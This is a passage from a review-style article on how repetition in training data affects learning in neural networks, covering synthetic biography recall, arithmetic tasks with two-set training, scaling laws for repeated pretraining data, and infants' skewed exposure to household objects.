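With 128,000 people, this schedule produced 94.9% accuracy. Zucchet and colleagues trained another model on only 83,000 people throughout to check whether the benefit came merely from having fewer people to learn about. That model reached 97.7% accuracy on them, which amounts to 63.3% of the full population, so the schedule had helped the model learn many more people. The size of the gain is uncertain because these results come from single runs and the researchers chose the best of several schedules.

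Charton and Kempe's arithmetic experiments also have plateaus that become shorter when some examples repeat, which suggests that the principle may extend beyond facts.

### How one repeated token speeds up learning of the others

*The emergence of sparse attention*, by some of the same researchers, explains the shorter plateau with a model simple enough to solve mathematically. Each input has T tokens, each a random list of d numbers, and the correct answer is a fixed linear function of the last token alone. The network takes a weighted average of the tokens and multiplies the result by a weight matrix. It has to learn both which token to attend to and how to transform it.

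At first, every token receives attention 1/T and the weights are zero. Let w measure how far the weights have moved toward the correct function, and let a be how much higher the relevant token's attention score is than the others'. For long inputs and large d, the early stage of gradient descent approximately follows

dw/dt = (1 + a)/(T√d) and da/dt = w/(T√d).

The weights begin to improve first, because *a* cannot grow while *w* is zero. Better weights then make attention to the relevant token more useful, and greater attention gives the weights a stronger signal. The two speed each other up, much as in the two-layer network discussed earlier. The plateau's length is roughly proportional to *T*√*d*, apart from a logarithmic factor, so it increases with the length of the input and the dimension of the tokens.

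Now suppose that, with probability p, the relevant token is one particular token that recurs throughout training. It plays the part of a famous person. Let r measure what the network has learned about the repeated token's direction, and w what it has learned about all the others. The early equations become

dr/dt = (p/T)(1 + a),

dw/dt = ((1 − p)/(T√d))(1 + a),

da/dt = (p/T)r + ((1 − p)/(T√d))w.

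Differentiating the last equation and substituting the first two gives

d²a/dt² = [(p² + (1 − p)²/d)/T²] × (1 + a).

Attention therefore grows at a rate of √(p²d + (1 − p)²)/(T√d). Compared with the case without repetition, the plateau's length is divided by about √(p²d + (1 − p)²). For d = 64, this gives:

| Probability of the repeated token | Plateau divided by | Length relative to no repetition |
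|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.20 | 0.83 |
| 0.25 | 2.14 | 0.47 |

Repeating a token 1% of the time has almost no effect. It divides the plateau's length by 1.003 when we include the small terms that the formula omits. Without those terms, the formula incorrectly gives a slightly longer plateau. Repeating the token 25% of the time cuts the plateau by more than half. The benefit also depends on d, because the network has to learn only one direction for the repeated token instead of all 64. In simulations of this network, the formula closely matched the measured plateaus.

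The simulations measured the loss on data without the repeated token, so the other tokens gained too. All tokens share the same attention, so when the network learns from the repeated token which position to attend to, this helps with any token that appears there. At p = 0.25, the network receives 25% less signal about the other directions, but r grows quickly and raises a, and the factor (1 + a) then speeds up learning in every direction.

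The advantage is temporary. Once the network has mostly learned which token to attend to, it still has to learn the other directions, which appear in training only 75% as often as they would without repetition. With attention fixed on the relevant token, each of these directions takes about a third longer to approach its correct value, so a network trained on evenly distributed data later overtakes one trained on repeated data.

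In this simple network, repetition slows the last stage without changing the final solution. A full transformer can also overfit to repeated tokens. The researchers trained transformers with two layers and four attention heads on a harder version in which the relevant token could appear anywhere. Repetition again shortened the plateau, especially for large d, but the formula no longer predicted its exact length. Repetition had a similar benefit in a task where the model has to learn pairs of symbols from context.

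They also considered repetition within a single input. If the relevant token appears B times, its initial share of attention is B times as large, and the plateau is about B times shorter. Zucchet and colleagues used similar repetition in their biographies, where every sentence contains the person's full name.

### The recall procedure transfers, but the facts do not

Learning how to look up people does not give a model any facts about those absent from its training data. Zucchet and colleagues tested their models on 16,000 such people. Soon after the plateau ended, the models began to favour particular wrong answers rather than spread probability over all possible answers, which would have been the best response. Their loss on these people rose above that of a model with no knowledge of individuals.

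For example, suppose a model gives 90% probability to one of 100 fields of study and divides the rest equally. If its choice is no better than chance, its average loss is 6.8, compared with 4.6 if it spreads the probability evenly. The trained model would also have done better by spreading its probability more evenly, but its recall circuit returned an answer for an unfamiliar name as it would for a familiar one.

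The models were, on average, less confident about unseen people than about those they had learned. This difference might help detect invented answers, but a model may still be confident in a particular wrong answer.

New people were also hard to add later. When the researchers fine-tuned a trained model on biographies of new people, its accuracy on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in biographies of the original people reduced the damage but did not prevent the initial drop. The attention patterns hardly changed, so the model seemed to have kept its recall procedure while overwriting stored facts. A small network without attention forgot in the same way, which supports this explanation.

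In a related experiment, the model trained on one group of people after another. It generally learned later groups more easily as its attention patterns improved, although switching groups many times early in training weakened this benefit. It also forgot earlier groups quickly. This is probably the clearest evidence for the distinction between procedure and facts, because it shows that practice with one group can speed up learning about another without preserving the facts about either.

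Rare people whom the model had already seen were easier to learn than new people. In one run with 128,000 people, 8,000 celebrities appeared about 89 times each, and everyone else appeared about 11 times. The model learned the celebrities well and reached about 50% accuracy on the others. Further training on the others raised their accuracy to nearly 70%, without the sudden collapse that new people caused.

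### Evidence from natural text

Several newer studies use web text or Wikipedia, but none adds or removes text about famous people while keeping the text about rare people fixed. They therefore test parts of the explanation but cannot show how large the celebrity effect is outside synthetic biographies.

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, inserted biographies of 20,000 invented people into educational web text, with each person appearing between 1 and 256 times. Their model rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer, and recall rose from 20% to 80% between about 10 and 100 presentations. The frequent people's biographies had the same format as the rare people's, but this did not make a handful of presentations enough for this small model. The study mainly tested low-precision arithmetic. Training with 4-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the number of presentations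 needed by 52%, while the average loss on web text rose by only about 2%. A small rise in average loss can therefore accompany a marked decline in how well a model learns rare facts.

*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* reports that language models learned to compare countries sooner when all countries were equally frequent. Zucchet and colleagues found that balanced data lengthen the plateau, although the country-comparison paper cites them as finding the reverse. The two sets of results may still be compatible, because skewed frequencies help most when a large population makes the plateau long, and there were only 215 countries and territories, compared with thousands of people in the biography experiments. Skewed frequencies also strengthened the models' early bias toward frequent countries.

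The share of comparison sentences in the training text also mattered. With skewed frequencies, the models never learned to compare countries by area when these sentences made up 0.01% of the text. They began to do so after about 2,500 steps at 0.1%, and within the first 1,000 steps at 1%. This fits the idea that a model needs enough examples of a task to develop a procedure for it, although the experiment did not examine recall circuits.

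Evidence from longer training is harder to compare with the three phases. Gottesman and colleagues tested their Wikipedia model every 20,000 steps. It had already learned some facts by the first test, then kept learning and forgetting facts, and learned the largest share in the last 20,000 steps. Zucchet and colleagues' standard runs lasted only 16,000 steps, so tests 20,000 steps apart could easily miss a plateau.

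Models that can already recall facts still have trouble with rare entities. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports on language models that continued training on documents containing updated facts. The best predictor of whether a model learned new facts about an entity was how often that entity had appeared in the original training. Models briefly learned facts about frequent entities and then forgot them, but they barely learned facts about rare ones and never learned some of them. This was also true for OLMo, even though the new documents resembled its original training text.

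## Why repeating a few examples can speed up learning of a whole task

The celebrity experiments involved facts about particular people. Arithmetic allows a stricter test, because researchers can generate almost unlimited problems, choose at random which ones to repeat, and check whether the model has learned a general procedure. On some arithmetic tasks, a transformer learns far more from seeing a limited set of problems many times than from the same amount of training on new problems.

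### Fewer problems with more repeats

Charton and Kempe trained small transformers on three tasks. The first was to find the greatest common divisor of two integers between 1 and 1 million, i.e. the largest number that divides both. The second was to multiply two such integers and give the remainder after dividing the product by 67. The third was to calculate the eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix, which describe how much the matrix stretches space in certain directions.

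About 61% of random pairs have a greatest common divisor of 1, so a model can look accurate by always answering 1. The researchers therefore tested 1,000 pairs for each divisor from 1 to 100 and counted how many of the 100 divisors the model predicted correctly. All models were trained on about one billion examples, including repeats. Models trained on 25 million distinct pairs, each used about 42 times, predicted 62 divisors correctly on average. Models trained on 50 million pairs predicted 60, and those trained on 100 million predicted 37. When almost all pairs appeared only once, models predicted 27.

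The best data budget grew with the length of training. After 30 million examples, models trained on 1 million or 5 million pairs had learned 20 divisors, compared with 13 for the others. The models with 1 million pairs then overfitted (their loss on new pairs rose while their loss on the training pairs kept falling) and never learned more than 21.

The contrast was sharper for multiplication modulo 67, where every model in this table had a training budget of 600 million.

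| Distinct examples | Average presentations of each | Average accuracy | Models above 50% | Models at 99% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 million | 600 | 1.6% | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 5 million | 120 | 3.8% | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 10 million | 60 | 4.4% | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 25 million | 24 | 40.4% | 13 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| 50 million | 12 | 59.5% | 22 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| 100 million | 6 | 5.4% | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
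| Unlimited | 1 | 3.0% | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Accuracy on this task rises in sudden steps, with plateaus just above 50% and near 99%, so the number of models that succeed is more informative than their average accuracy. The models trained on unlimited data always answered zero, which is correct about 3% of the time. Those trained on 10 million or fewer distinct examples overfitted. When the researchers extended training to 2 billion examples, counting repeats, 5 of the 19 models with 100 million distinct examples reached 99%, but no model with unlimited data learned the task.

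The evidence from computing eigenvalues is weaker. In earlier work with unlimited data, transformers needed eight layers to handle 10 × 10 matrices. Charton and Kempe trained four-layer models, and 4 of 30 learned the task with limited data, compared with 0 of 5 with unlimited data. With so few runs, that difference could easily be due to chance.

### Two-set training

A small dataset allows many repeats but leads to overfitting, which a large dataset prevents. Charton and Kempe combined frequent repetition with a large dataset in a method they call two-set training. They choose S of the N available examples at random to repeat more often, so these differ from the rest only in frequency. Each presentation draws from this subset with probability p and from the other examples otherwise. Over a training budget of T presentations, each example in the subset appears about pT/S times and every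 other example about (1 − p)T/(N − S) times.

The greatest common divisor experiment used 100 million distinct pairs and a training budget of 600 million presentations. A quarter of the presentations came from a subset of 50,000 pairs, so each of those pairs appeared about 3,000 times and every other pair appeared 4.5 times on average. This two-set training raised the score from 37 divisors to 69. The paper also gives the baseline as 27, which would make the gain larger. When the remaining pairs were always new, two-set training raised the score from 25 to 67.

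For multiplication with 100 million distinct examples, 14 of 26 models trained with a repeated subset reached 99% accuracy, compared with none of 30 trained without one. With unlimited data, 15 of 26 models with a repeated subset reached it. These figures come from the best of six settings. The benefit was less clear with 25 million distinct examples, where the whole dataset already repeated often. In that case, 5 of 10 models with a repeated subset passed 50% accuracy, about the same proportion as with even sampling.

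Choosing the repeated subset by its content mostly worked no better than choosing it at random. Across four settings for greatest common divisors, models predicted 59 to 69 divisors with random subsets, but only 30 to 54 with subsets of the easiest divisors. Subsets with more small integers and more large divisors raised the range to 62 to 73. The fastest model with this selection reached 60 divisors after 88 million examples, compared with 373 million for random subsets. However, models trained only on examples selected this way predict 91 divisors, so these examples are useful even without a separate repeated subset.

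*Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, a linear classifier with abundant data performs best when trained on only the hardest examples, with the rest discarded. This does not conflict with the result for two-set training, which keeps every example and changes only how often each appears.

The repeated subset does not have to stay the same throughout training. The researchers replaced a subset of 250,000 pairs once the model had seen each pair 25, 50 or 100 times. With p at 0.25, these models still predicted 61 to 63 divisors. Making frequency fall gradually from one example to the next worked about as well as using two separate sets.

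The composition of each batch mattered far more. A batch is the group of examples used to calculate one gradient step, and Charton and Kempe used batches of 64. Their usual batches mixed repeated examples with others. When each batch came entirely from one set or the other, models never predicted more than 15 divisors and accuracy on multiplication stayed around 4%, even though each example appeared just as often overall.

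### Gradient noise, batch reuse and biased inputs

*Less Data, Faster Training* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) investigated why small datasets can speed up learning. Many of its tests used sparse parity, a task in which each input is a list of values that are either 1 or −1. The label is the product of a few of these values, and the network has to learn which ones. In the main version, the label depended on six of 20 values.

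One experiment compared training a two-layer network on all 1,048,576 possible inputs with training it on a random sample of 16,384. Both used full-batch gradient descent, which calculates each step from every training example. The network needed about 1,500 steps on the sample and more than 2,000 on the full set. Each step on the sample also took 64 times less computation, so training on the sample took at least 85 times less computation in total.

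Learning was faster on the smaller dataset even with full-batch gradient descent, which counts against an explanation based on gradient noise. This noise arises because a small batch gives only a rough estimate of the gradient for the whole dataset. Reducing the differences between batches can speed up learning, but full-batch gradient descent uses the whole dataset at every step, so it has no such differences to reduce.

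Another explanation is that taking repeated steps on one batch makes the learning algorithm more powerful. When every example is new, the network's gradients mainly capture correlations between the labels and functions of the inputs. Reusing a batch also lets later steps depend on other functions of the labels, such as their squares, which makes some tasks much easier in theory. This helps explain fast learning when the label is a continuous number. But in parity, the square of every label is 1, so it adds no information. Reuse alone also cannot explain the difference between the two datasets in the full-batch runs, because those runs reused both datasets at every step.

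Chance imbalances in the inputs are a third possible explanation. In a random sample, a particular value might be 1 slightly more than half the time. Such imbalances create correlations between individual values and the label, which can reveal which values are relevant. With k relevant values and N examples, however, the strength of this signal is on the order of N^(−k/2), which is less than one trillionth for the main experiment.

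Liu and colleagues also tested this explanation. When they balanced every value in the small dataset, the advantage remained. When they gave an endless supply of new examples the same imbalances as a small sample, learning sped up only modestly unless the sample had fewer than about 32 examples. Input imbalances can therefore help, but they don't explain most of the effect.

### How a small sample changes the balance between layers

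In Liu and colleagues' own explanation, the input weights of the two-layer network discussed earlier learn slowly while the output weights are tiny. Training on a small sample can make the output weights grow sooner, even if the cause of that growth is unrelated to the task.

Their mathematical model has one hidden unit. The input x has d values, the label y is the product of the first two, and the output is ½a(w·x)². Here w is a list of input weights with a total length of 1, and a is a single output weight. Training increases the average product of the label and the output. Before w is rescaled to length 1, gradient descent in small steps gives

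da/dt = ½q, where q = average of y(w·x)², and

dw/dt = a × average of y(w·x)x.

Training has to adjust the weights w to pick out the two relevant values, but w barely changes while a is close to zero. Over all possible inputs, q equals 2w₁w₂, which is on the order of 1/d for random starting weights, where d is the number of values. In a sample of N examples, q differs from this by a random error on the order of 1/√N. With 100 values and 1,000 examples, the error is about 0.03 and 2w₁w₂ is about 0.01, so the error mostly determines how fast a grows. Once a is larger, training on the full data changes w faster.

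The error has to move a in a useful direction, and Liu and colleagues prove that this happens with a fixed probability. They then prove that training on a sample before switching to the full data takes about (Nd)^(1/4) steps, apart from logarithmic factors. Training on the full data from the start takes about √m steps, where m is the number of hidden units. The proof covers only the case of two relevant values and samples of d to d² examples. The main experiment had six relevant values and a sample far larger than d², so the theorem does not apply to it directly.

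In a stronger test, Liu and colleagues first trained networks on a small dataset with random labels, which contained no information about the task, then switched to a large dataset with correct labels. On parity and on a task with continuous labels, this sped up learning about as much as starting with a small, correctly labeled dataset did. A phase of training on random labels also helped a transformer learn modular addition. The networks could not have learned any part of the task from random labels, so the benefit must have come from some other change to the weights.

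If that change is a better balance between layers, adjusting the layers directly should remove the advantage of small datasets. This largely happened in ordinary networks without attention. Smaller starting weights in the first layer and larger ones in the others removed the advantage on the parity task. A higher learning rate for the input layer than for the output layer greatly reduced it. AdamW, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, also removed it in these networks.

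The gap is harder to explain in transformers, because it remained even though Liu and colleagues trained all of theirs with AdamW. Changing the starting scale of the weights that determine attention scores narrowed it. The best scale was eight times the default for new data but only twice the default for a small dataset with 100 passes. Normalizing the vectors that produce the scores nearly closed the gap on parity but slowed learning of modular addition. The balance between layers is therefore a well-supported explanation for simple networks but only a partial one for transformers, which Charton and Kempe used.

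### Whether the same explanation covers two-set training

Liu and colleagues usually trained on a small dataset first and then on larger ones. They compare this to two-set training but did not test batches that mix repeated and new examples. Charton and Kempe's results still allow an indirect check. If chance biases in the sample drive the speedup, the size of the speedup should depend on how concentrated the training is, not simply on how often the subset repeats.

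The effective number of examples, introduced earlier, measures this concentration. For two-set training it is

1 / [p²/S + (1 − p)²/(N − S)].

The chance error in an average over the training distribution is inversely proportional to the square root of this number. With unlimited new data, the formula reduces to S/p². The table gives the formula's value for Charton and Kempe's six multiplication settings. Each success count is the number of models, out of 26, that passed 50% accuracy.

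| p | Subset size | Repeats in subset | Effective number, unlimited data | Successes | Effective number, 100 million examples | Successes |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 0.5 million | 120 | 50 million | 25 | 36 million | 20 |
| 0.1 | 1 million | 60 | 100 million | 0 | 55 million | 22 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 million | 60 | 40 million | 24 | 33 million | 20 |
| 0.25 | 5 million | 30 | 80 million | 5 | 54 million | 24 |
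| 0.5 | 10 million | 30 | 40 million | 23 | 36 million | 23 |
| 0.75 | 25 million | 18 | 44 million | 20 | 43 million | 23 |

Training usually succeeded when the effective number was between 33 and 55 million and usually failed at 80 million or more. The pattern was the same when all examples were sampled equally often, where some runs succeeded with 25 and 50 million distinct examples but none with 100 million. The number of repeats predicts success much less well. With unlimited data, 60 repeats gave no successes in one setting and 24 successes in another.

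This pattern fits the idea that chance biases speed up learning, but it would also fit other explanations in which concentrating training on a few examples matters. Chance biases do not explain why the models failed when repeated and new examples were in separate batches, since separating them leaves the effective number of examples and the average gradient unchanged. Something about how the network combines examples within a single step must also matter, but neither paper identifies it.

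For greatest common divisors, the effective number alone does not predict the final score. The best two-set run with unlimited data had an effective number of 800,000 and predicted 67 divisors, while training on a single set of 1 million examples led to overfitting and a score of 21. The new examples in the two-set run evidently prevented the overfitting that so much repetition would otherwise have caused.

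### Fine-tuning and image training

In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) found a similar advantage in pre-trained language models. They fine-tuned the models on long written solutions and tested them on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. Every run had a training budget of 51,200 examples. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

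| Passes | Distinct examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

The researchers chose the learning rate that worked best for a single pass, so the tuning did not favour repetition. But much of the gain may have come from the model finishing more of its answers. Olmo3-7B finished only 24% of its answers after one pass and about 89% after 32. If those rates apply to the runs in the table, about 72% of finished answers were correct after one pass and 44% after 32. This drop does not show that repetition made reasoning worse, because the model may have finished easier problems more often after one pass. Since the completion rate also changed, the rise from 17% to 39% does not measure improved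 reasoning alone.

Fine-tuning on solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as fine-tuning on correct ones. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repetition may bring out abilities the model already had instead of teaching new ones. In that case, the effect would differ from the one in the arithmetic experiments, where models started without any relevant knowledge. The repeated runs also caused less forgetting, as measured by a broad knowledge test, than single passes over larger datasets.

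Results from image training are mixed. In *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation*, Barseghyan, Vanyan and colleagues (2026) trained networks on seven unlabeled image collections using self-distillation, in which one network learns to match another's output for a different view of the same image. On Maxar, a collection of 51 million satellite images, training on a random 1.5% of the images gave 92.24% accuracy on later classification tasks, compared with 89.12% for the full collection. Both runs processed 200 million images, counting repeats, so the network saw each image about 267 times in the subset and about four times in the full collection.

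That comparison classified each test image by its nearest neighbours in the representation. With a linear readout, the smaller collection's advantage was only 0.76 percentage points, so training on the full collection had produced a representation with nearly as much information that a linear readout could use. On ImageNet, a more varied collection of labelled images, halving the number of images lowered nearest-neighbour accuracy by 4.65 points at a training budget of 100 million, although it slightly improved accuracy at a budget of 20 million.

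Satellite collections contain many near-duplicates, so removing images may reduce variety only slightly. But the experiments do not separate the effect of using fewer images from that of repeating them more. Each result also comes from a single run. Repeated images usually had different cropping or colours each time, and because the repetition was not exact, the results are hard to compare with those from arithmetic.

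### Repetition in language-model pretraining

In language-model pretraining, repeating a small subset can do disproportionate harm. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on 100 billion tokens in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*. In their main experiment, 90% of the training tokens were unique and 10% came from a small repeated subset. This closely resembles two-set training with p at 0.1, but the repetition harmed the models instead of speeding up their learning.

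When the subset was 0.1% of the training budget and the model trained on it 100 times, a model with 800 million weights performed only about as well as a normal model half its size or smaller. Repeating a larger subset a few times did little damage, as did repeating a tiny one very many times. The damage was greatest between these extremes, roughly where the loss on the repeated text approached zero. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that in this middle range the model can memorize the subset, but only by using a large share of its capacity.

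The damage was greatest for copying, a general skill that does not depend on the content of the text. With 3% repeated data at the worst frequency, models copied a repeated paragraph only as well as normal models one third their size, even though their overall loss matched that of models at most 15% smaller. Repetition also weakened induction heads, attention components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. Repetition therefore harmed a shared mechanism here, whereas in the biography experiments it helped a shared recall circuit form sooner.

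Repeating the whole dataset a few times is much safer. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained a model with 8.7 billion weights on four passes over 44 billion tokens. Its loss on new text was only 0.5% higher than that of a model trained once on 178 billion tokens. They estimated the effective amount of data as

U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)),

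where U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is about 15. By this formula, four passes are worth 3.7 passes of new data and 16 passes are worth 10.5. No number of passes is worth more than 16.

The formula allows repetition to become useless but never harmful. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, found that it underestimated the loss at high repetition, especially in large models. They count repeated tokens as new data but add a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form, the penalty is

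P × R × N/U,

where N is the number of weights in the model and P is a constant estimated from the data. Doubling the model's size doubles the penalty, as does halving the unique data. The version that fitted best has the penalty growing faster than in proportion to the number of extra passes.

For a fixed amount of computation, Muennighoff and colleagues recommended smaller models with more passes over the data, while Lovelace and colleagues recommend larger models with fewer passes. In one test with 500 million unique tokens, Lovelace's rule gave a model with 2.2 billion weights trained for three passes, and Muennighoff's gave one with 950 million weights trained for seven. The larger model had a perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) of 17.7, compared with 19.3 for the smaller one, and also did better on other language tasks.

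Regularization can reduce the overfitting that repetition causes. Raising weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 reduced P by about 70%. In the simplest form of the penalty, a model could then make about 3.3 times as many extra passes with the same amount of overfitting.

### When repetition helps and when it causes overfitting

Repetition helps most when a model has trouble starting to learn. Without it, transformers stayed at chance on modular multiplication even though they had more than enough examples to define the task. Liu and colleagues expect no such benefit in linear regression, where the loss has no obstacles to starting. They also doubt the effect would be visible in most web text, which lacks a single clear structure and already contains many duplicates. Charton and Kempe suggest that those duplicates may already be helping language models, but nobody has tested this by removing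 them and checking whether the plateau gets longer.

The model also has to begin learning the general task before it overfits. Charton and Kempe trained ten models on the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices, using the same 200,000 examples but different random seeds. Six began to overfit early and stayed at about 2% accuracy. The other four began to learn first, passed 95%, and overfit only much later. The same amount of repetition can therefore succeed or fail depending on the random seed.

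The model still needs enough varied data to learn the rest of the task. The amount depends on the length of training, because a small dataset that gives the fastest start may limit the final result. The advantage of two-set training can also fade. For greatest common divisors with 50 million distinct pairs, sampling all pairs equally often had nearly caught up by a training budget of one billion. This supports starting with a concentrated subset and then broadening the data, as in Liu and colleagues' work and the best biography schedule.

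Memorization alone is a poor sign that repetition has become harmful. In Hernandez and colleagues' models, harm peaked as the loss on repeated text approached zero. In Kopiczko and colleagues' experiments, accuracy kept rising until the models predicted almost every training token correctly, then levelled off in Olmo3-7B and fell in the Qwen models. Loss on held-out solutions rose while accuracy on the reasoning tests was still improving, so using that loss to decide when to stop would have ended training too early. Qwen3-4B's accuracy peaked at eight passes, when it predicted 96% of training tokens correctly, so waiting for complete memorization would have meant training past the peak.

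## Whether repeated exposure to one object helps with new members of its category

In the arithmetic experiments, each repeat was an identical problem, but a cup looks slightly different every time someone sees it because the angle, light and surroundings change. Infants see the same few objects in this way for months, and by about their first birthday they recognize an unfamiliar cup or shoe as readily as their own. Most research on people and on machine learning suggests that this should require seeing many different cups. Ramirez and colleagues propose that varied views of a few objects can also prepare a learner to recognize new members of the category.

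### The objects infants see at mealtimes

The proposal builds on a case study by the psychologist Carolyn Mervis, who tracked her one-year-old son's experience of ducks. He saw three "ducks" very often: a lifelike toy mallard, a soap dish and a Donald Duck sweet dispenser. To find out whether a few objects typically dominate infants' experience of a category in this way, Ramirez and colleagues analysed head-camera recordings of 87 mealtimes from 14 infants aged 7 to 11 months. They sampled one frame every five seconds, giving 11,549 images in which coders identified each individual bottle, bowl, chair, cup, door, spoon, table and window.

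On average, the object an infant saw most often in a category made up 48% of that category's appearances, and the top three objects made up 78%. The top object's share ranged from 29% for chairs to 75% for tables. Within a single meal, the averages rose to 61% for the top object and 92% for the top three. A category with the overall average shares would be equivalent to at most 3.6 equally common objects, no matter how many objects from that category were in the home.

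The researchers then measured how similar the images in each category were by counting the pixels in each colour range and correlating these counts for every pair of images. Pairs showing the dominant object were more similar on average than other pairs, but many pairs showing that object were very different.

The researchers drew a graph for each infant and category, linking two images if their similarity was in the top 10%. They call a set of images "lumpy" if it contains clusters of close matches and the clusters are also linked to one another. They measured lumpiness by average degree, which is the mean number of links per image, and average connectivity, which is the mean number of routes between two images, counting only routes that have no other image in common. Both were higher in the infants' graphs than in graphs of randomly placed points, and higher among images of the dominant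 object than among images of the others.

Random points are a weak comparison, because neighbouring video frames look alike. A later version of the paper added graphs with the object labels shuffled in blocks of consecutive frames. Longer blocks gave higher connectivity, so part of the lumpiness comes from the continuity of the video. Comparing the colours of whole images also includes the background, such as the kitchen around a cup, as well as the object itself. Nobody tested what these infants had learned, so the recordings cannot show that lumpiness helped them.

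### Networks trained on one dominant object

To test learning, Ramirez and colleagues trained neural networks on images of airplanes, beds, bottles, cameras, cars and chairs, which they made with ShapeNet, a library of three-dimensional object models. As in the earlier cup example, each category had six objects, and one of them supplied 35% of the images in the skewed sets, a milder skew than the average infant experiences. The researchers made three pairs of training sets and used them to train ResNet-18, the 50-layer ResNet-50, and TinyViT, a small vision transformer, from random starting weights. They also ran a similar comparison with photographs of animal faces.

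The test images showed objects or animals absent from training. All three networks recognized these new members more accurately after skewed training, on both kinds of image. A statistical model of the results estimated the advantage at 3.83, presumably in percentage points of accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8 to 4.8. ResNet-50 averaged 57.3% after even training on the ShapeNet objects, where guessing would give 16.7%. Adding 3.83 points would raise its accuracy to about 61%, so most of its errors would remain. Accuracy also varied between repeated runs, with a standard deviation of about 3 points, so a single pair of runs could easily have shown the opposite effect.

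An earlier version of the paper reports several variations on the experiment.

| Variation | Advantage of the skewed set (points) |
|---|---:|
| 10,285 images, same number of objects | 3.7 |
| 10,285 images, more objects | 2.0 |
| A different dominant object in each category | 2.3 |
| All objects shown at similar sizes | 2.4 |
| ImageNet photographs of animals | 1.9 to 2.4 |

In the ImageNet test, the labels identified breeds and species but not individual animals, so the dominant item in the "dog" category was a breed, and the test images showed a breed absent from training. If the effect is real there too, it can come from repeated exposure to a group of similar animals rather than to one individual. But this test used only 300 images and four training runs per condition.

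### What differed besides frequency

These experiments did not test the effect of showing the same photograph more often. The ResNet-50 networks trained for 50 epochs, so every image appeared 50 times in both conditions, with random flips and small rotations. The dominant object had more images, each a new view, so its frequency and variety of views increased together. Either change could have produced the benefit.

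The face experiment has other complications besides the smaller number of animals in its skewed sets. Its even sets had one photograph of each animal, so it compared some repetition of individuals with none, whereas the ShapeNet networks were shown every object many times in both conditions. The researchers also added mirrored images to the face data, which provide less variety than new photographs would.

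Another concern is that the 3,600 images in the ShapeNet test set showed only 12 objects, two per category. In the exemplar model described earlier, a frequent exemplar mainly helps with new items that resemble it, so a dominant chair that happened to look like the two test chairs could raise accuracy without helping with chairs in general. Repeating the same training cannot rule this out. The result with different dominant objects makes it less likely, but a larger set of test objects would be more convincing.

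It is also uncertain whether lumpiness explains the benefit. Ramirez and colleagues measured the average degree of their training sets with four kinds of image similarity, including GIST, PE-Spatial and CLIP. GIST compares the coarse layout of edges. PE-Spatial and CLIP use representations from trained networks, and PE-Spatial retains more information than CLIP about where things are in the image.

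| Similarity measure | Objects, even | Objects, skewed | Faces, even | Faces, skewed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Colour | 21.0 | 30.0 | 10.8 | 11.3 |
| GIST | 26.9 | 28.4 | 10.5 | 9.7 |
| PE-Spatial | 24.0 | 30.0 | 11.3 | 12.0 |
| CLIP | 27.7 | 29.2 | 12.3 | 9.8 |

For the objects, skewed training sets were clearly lumpier by two measures. For the faces, two measures rose slightly and two fell, although networks trained on the skewed sets still generalized better. The researchers argue that the right measure depends on the images, and that PE-Spatial suits faces because it compares corresponding parts. Their argument is reasonable, but the measure would be stronger evidence if they had chosen it before seeing which training sets worked better.

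Another test in the earlier version changed the similarity structure without making any object dominant. An algorithm started with a random set of images and made only swaps that brought the set closer to a target. Sets with the smallest or largest average distance between images led to poor generalization, while sets in which the distances varied least led to good generalization. This suggests that the pattern of distances between images matters, whichever objects they show. The researchers think ordinary image augmentation, which adds cropped or altered copies of a picture, may work partly by creating similar clusters.

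### Evidence that more exemplars help

Networks trained on only one object per category are poor at recognizing new members of that category. *The Toybox Dataset of Egocentric Visual Object Transformations* (2018) describes videos of objects from 12 categories, filmed from the viewpoint of the person handling them. The experiments kept the number of training images at 1,100 per category and varied how many objects they showed. With a single object per category, networks got 60.6% of test images wrong, compared with 91.7% for guessing. In a separate test of view variety, networks that saw just one image of each of several objects got only 33.0% wrong, despite training on far fewer images.

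More views of each object also helped, but the gains became modest after about five to ten views. *Exploit Clues from Views* (2020) found a similar limit when training representations for use on new categories, with accuracy levelling off at around eight views per object and 40 objects per class. When there were few objects, more views of each partly made up for the lack of variety.

Extra views of one item can also improve performance on other items. *Improved Generalization of Weight Space Networks via Augmentations* (2024) studied networks that take another network's weights as input. Each input network encoded an image, and several networks that encoded the same image served as its "views". Increasing the number of views per training image from one to nine improved accuracy on new views of those images and on images not seen in training. The gains shrank as views were added but were still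 significant at nine.

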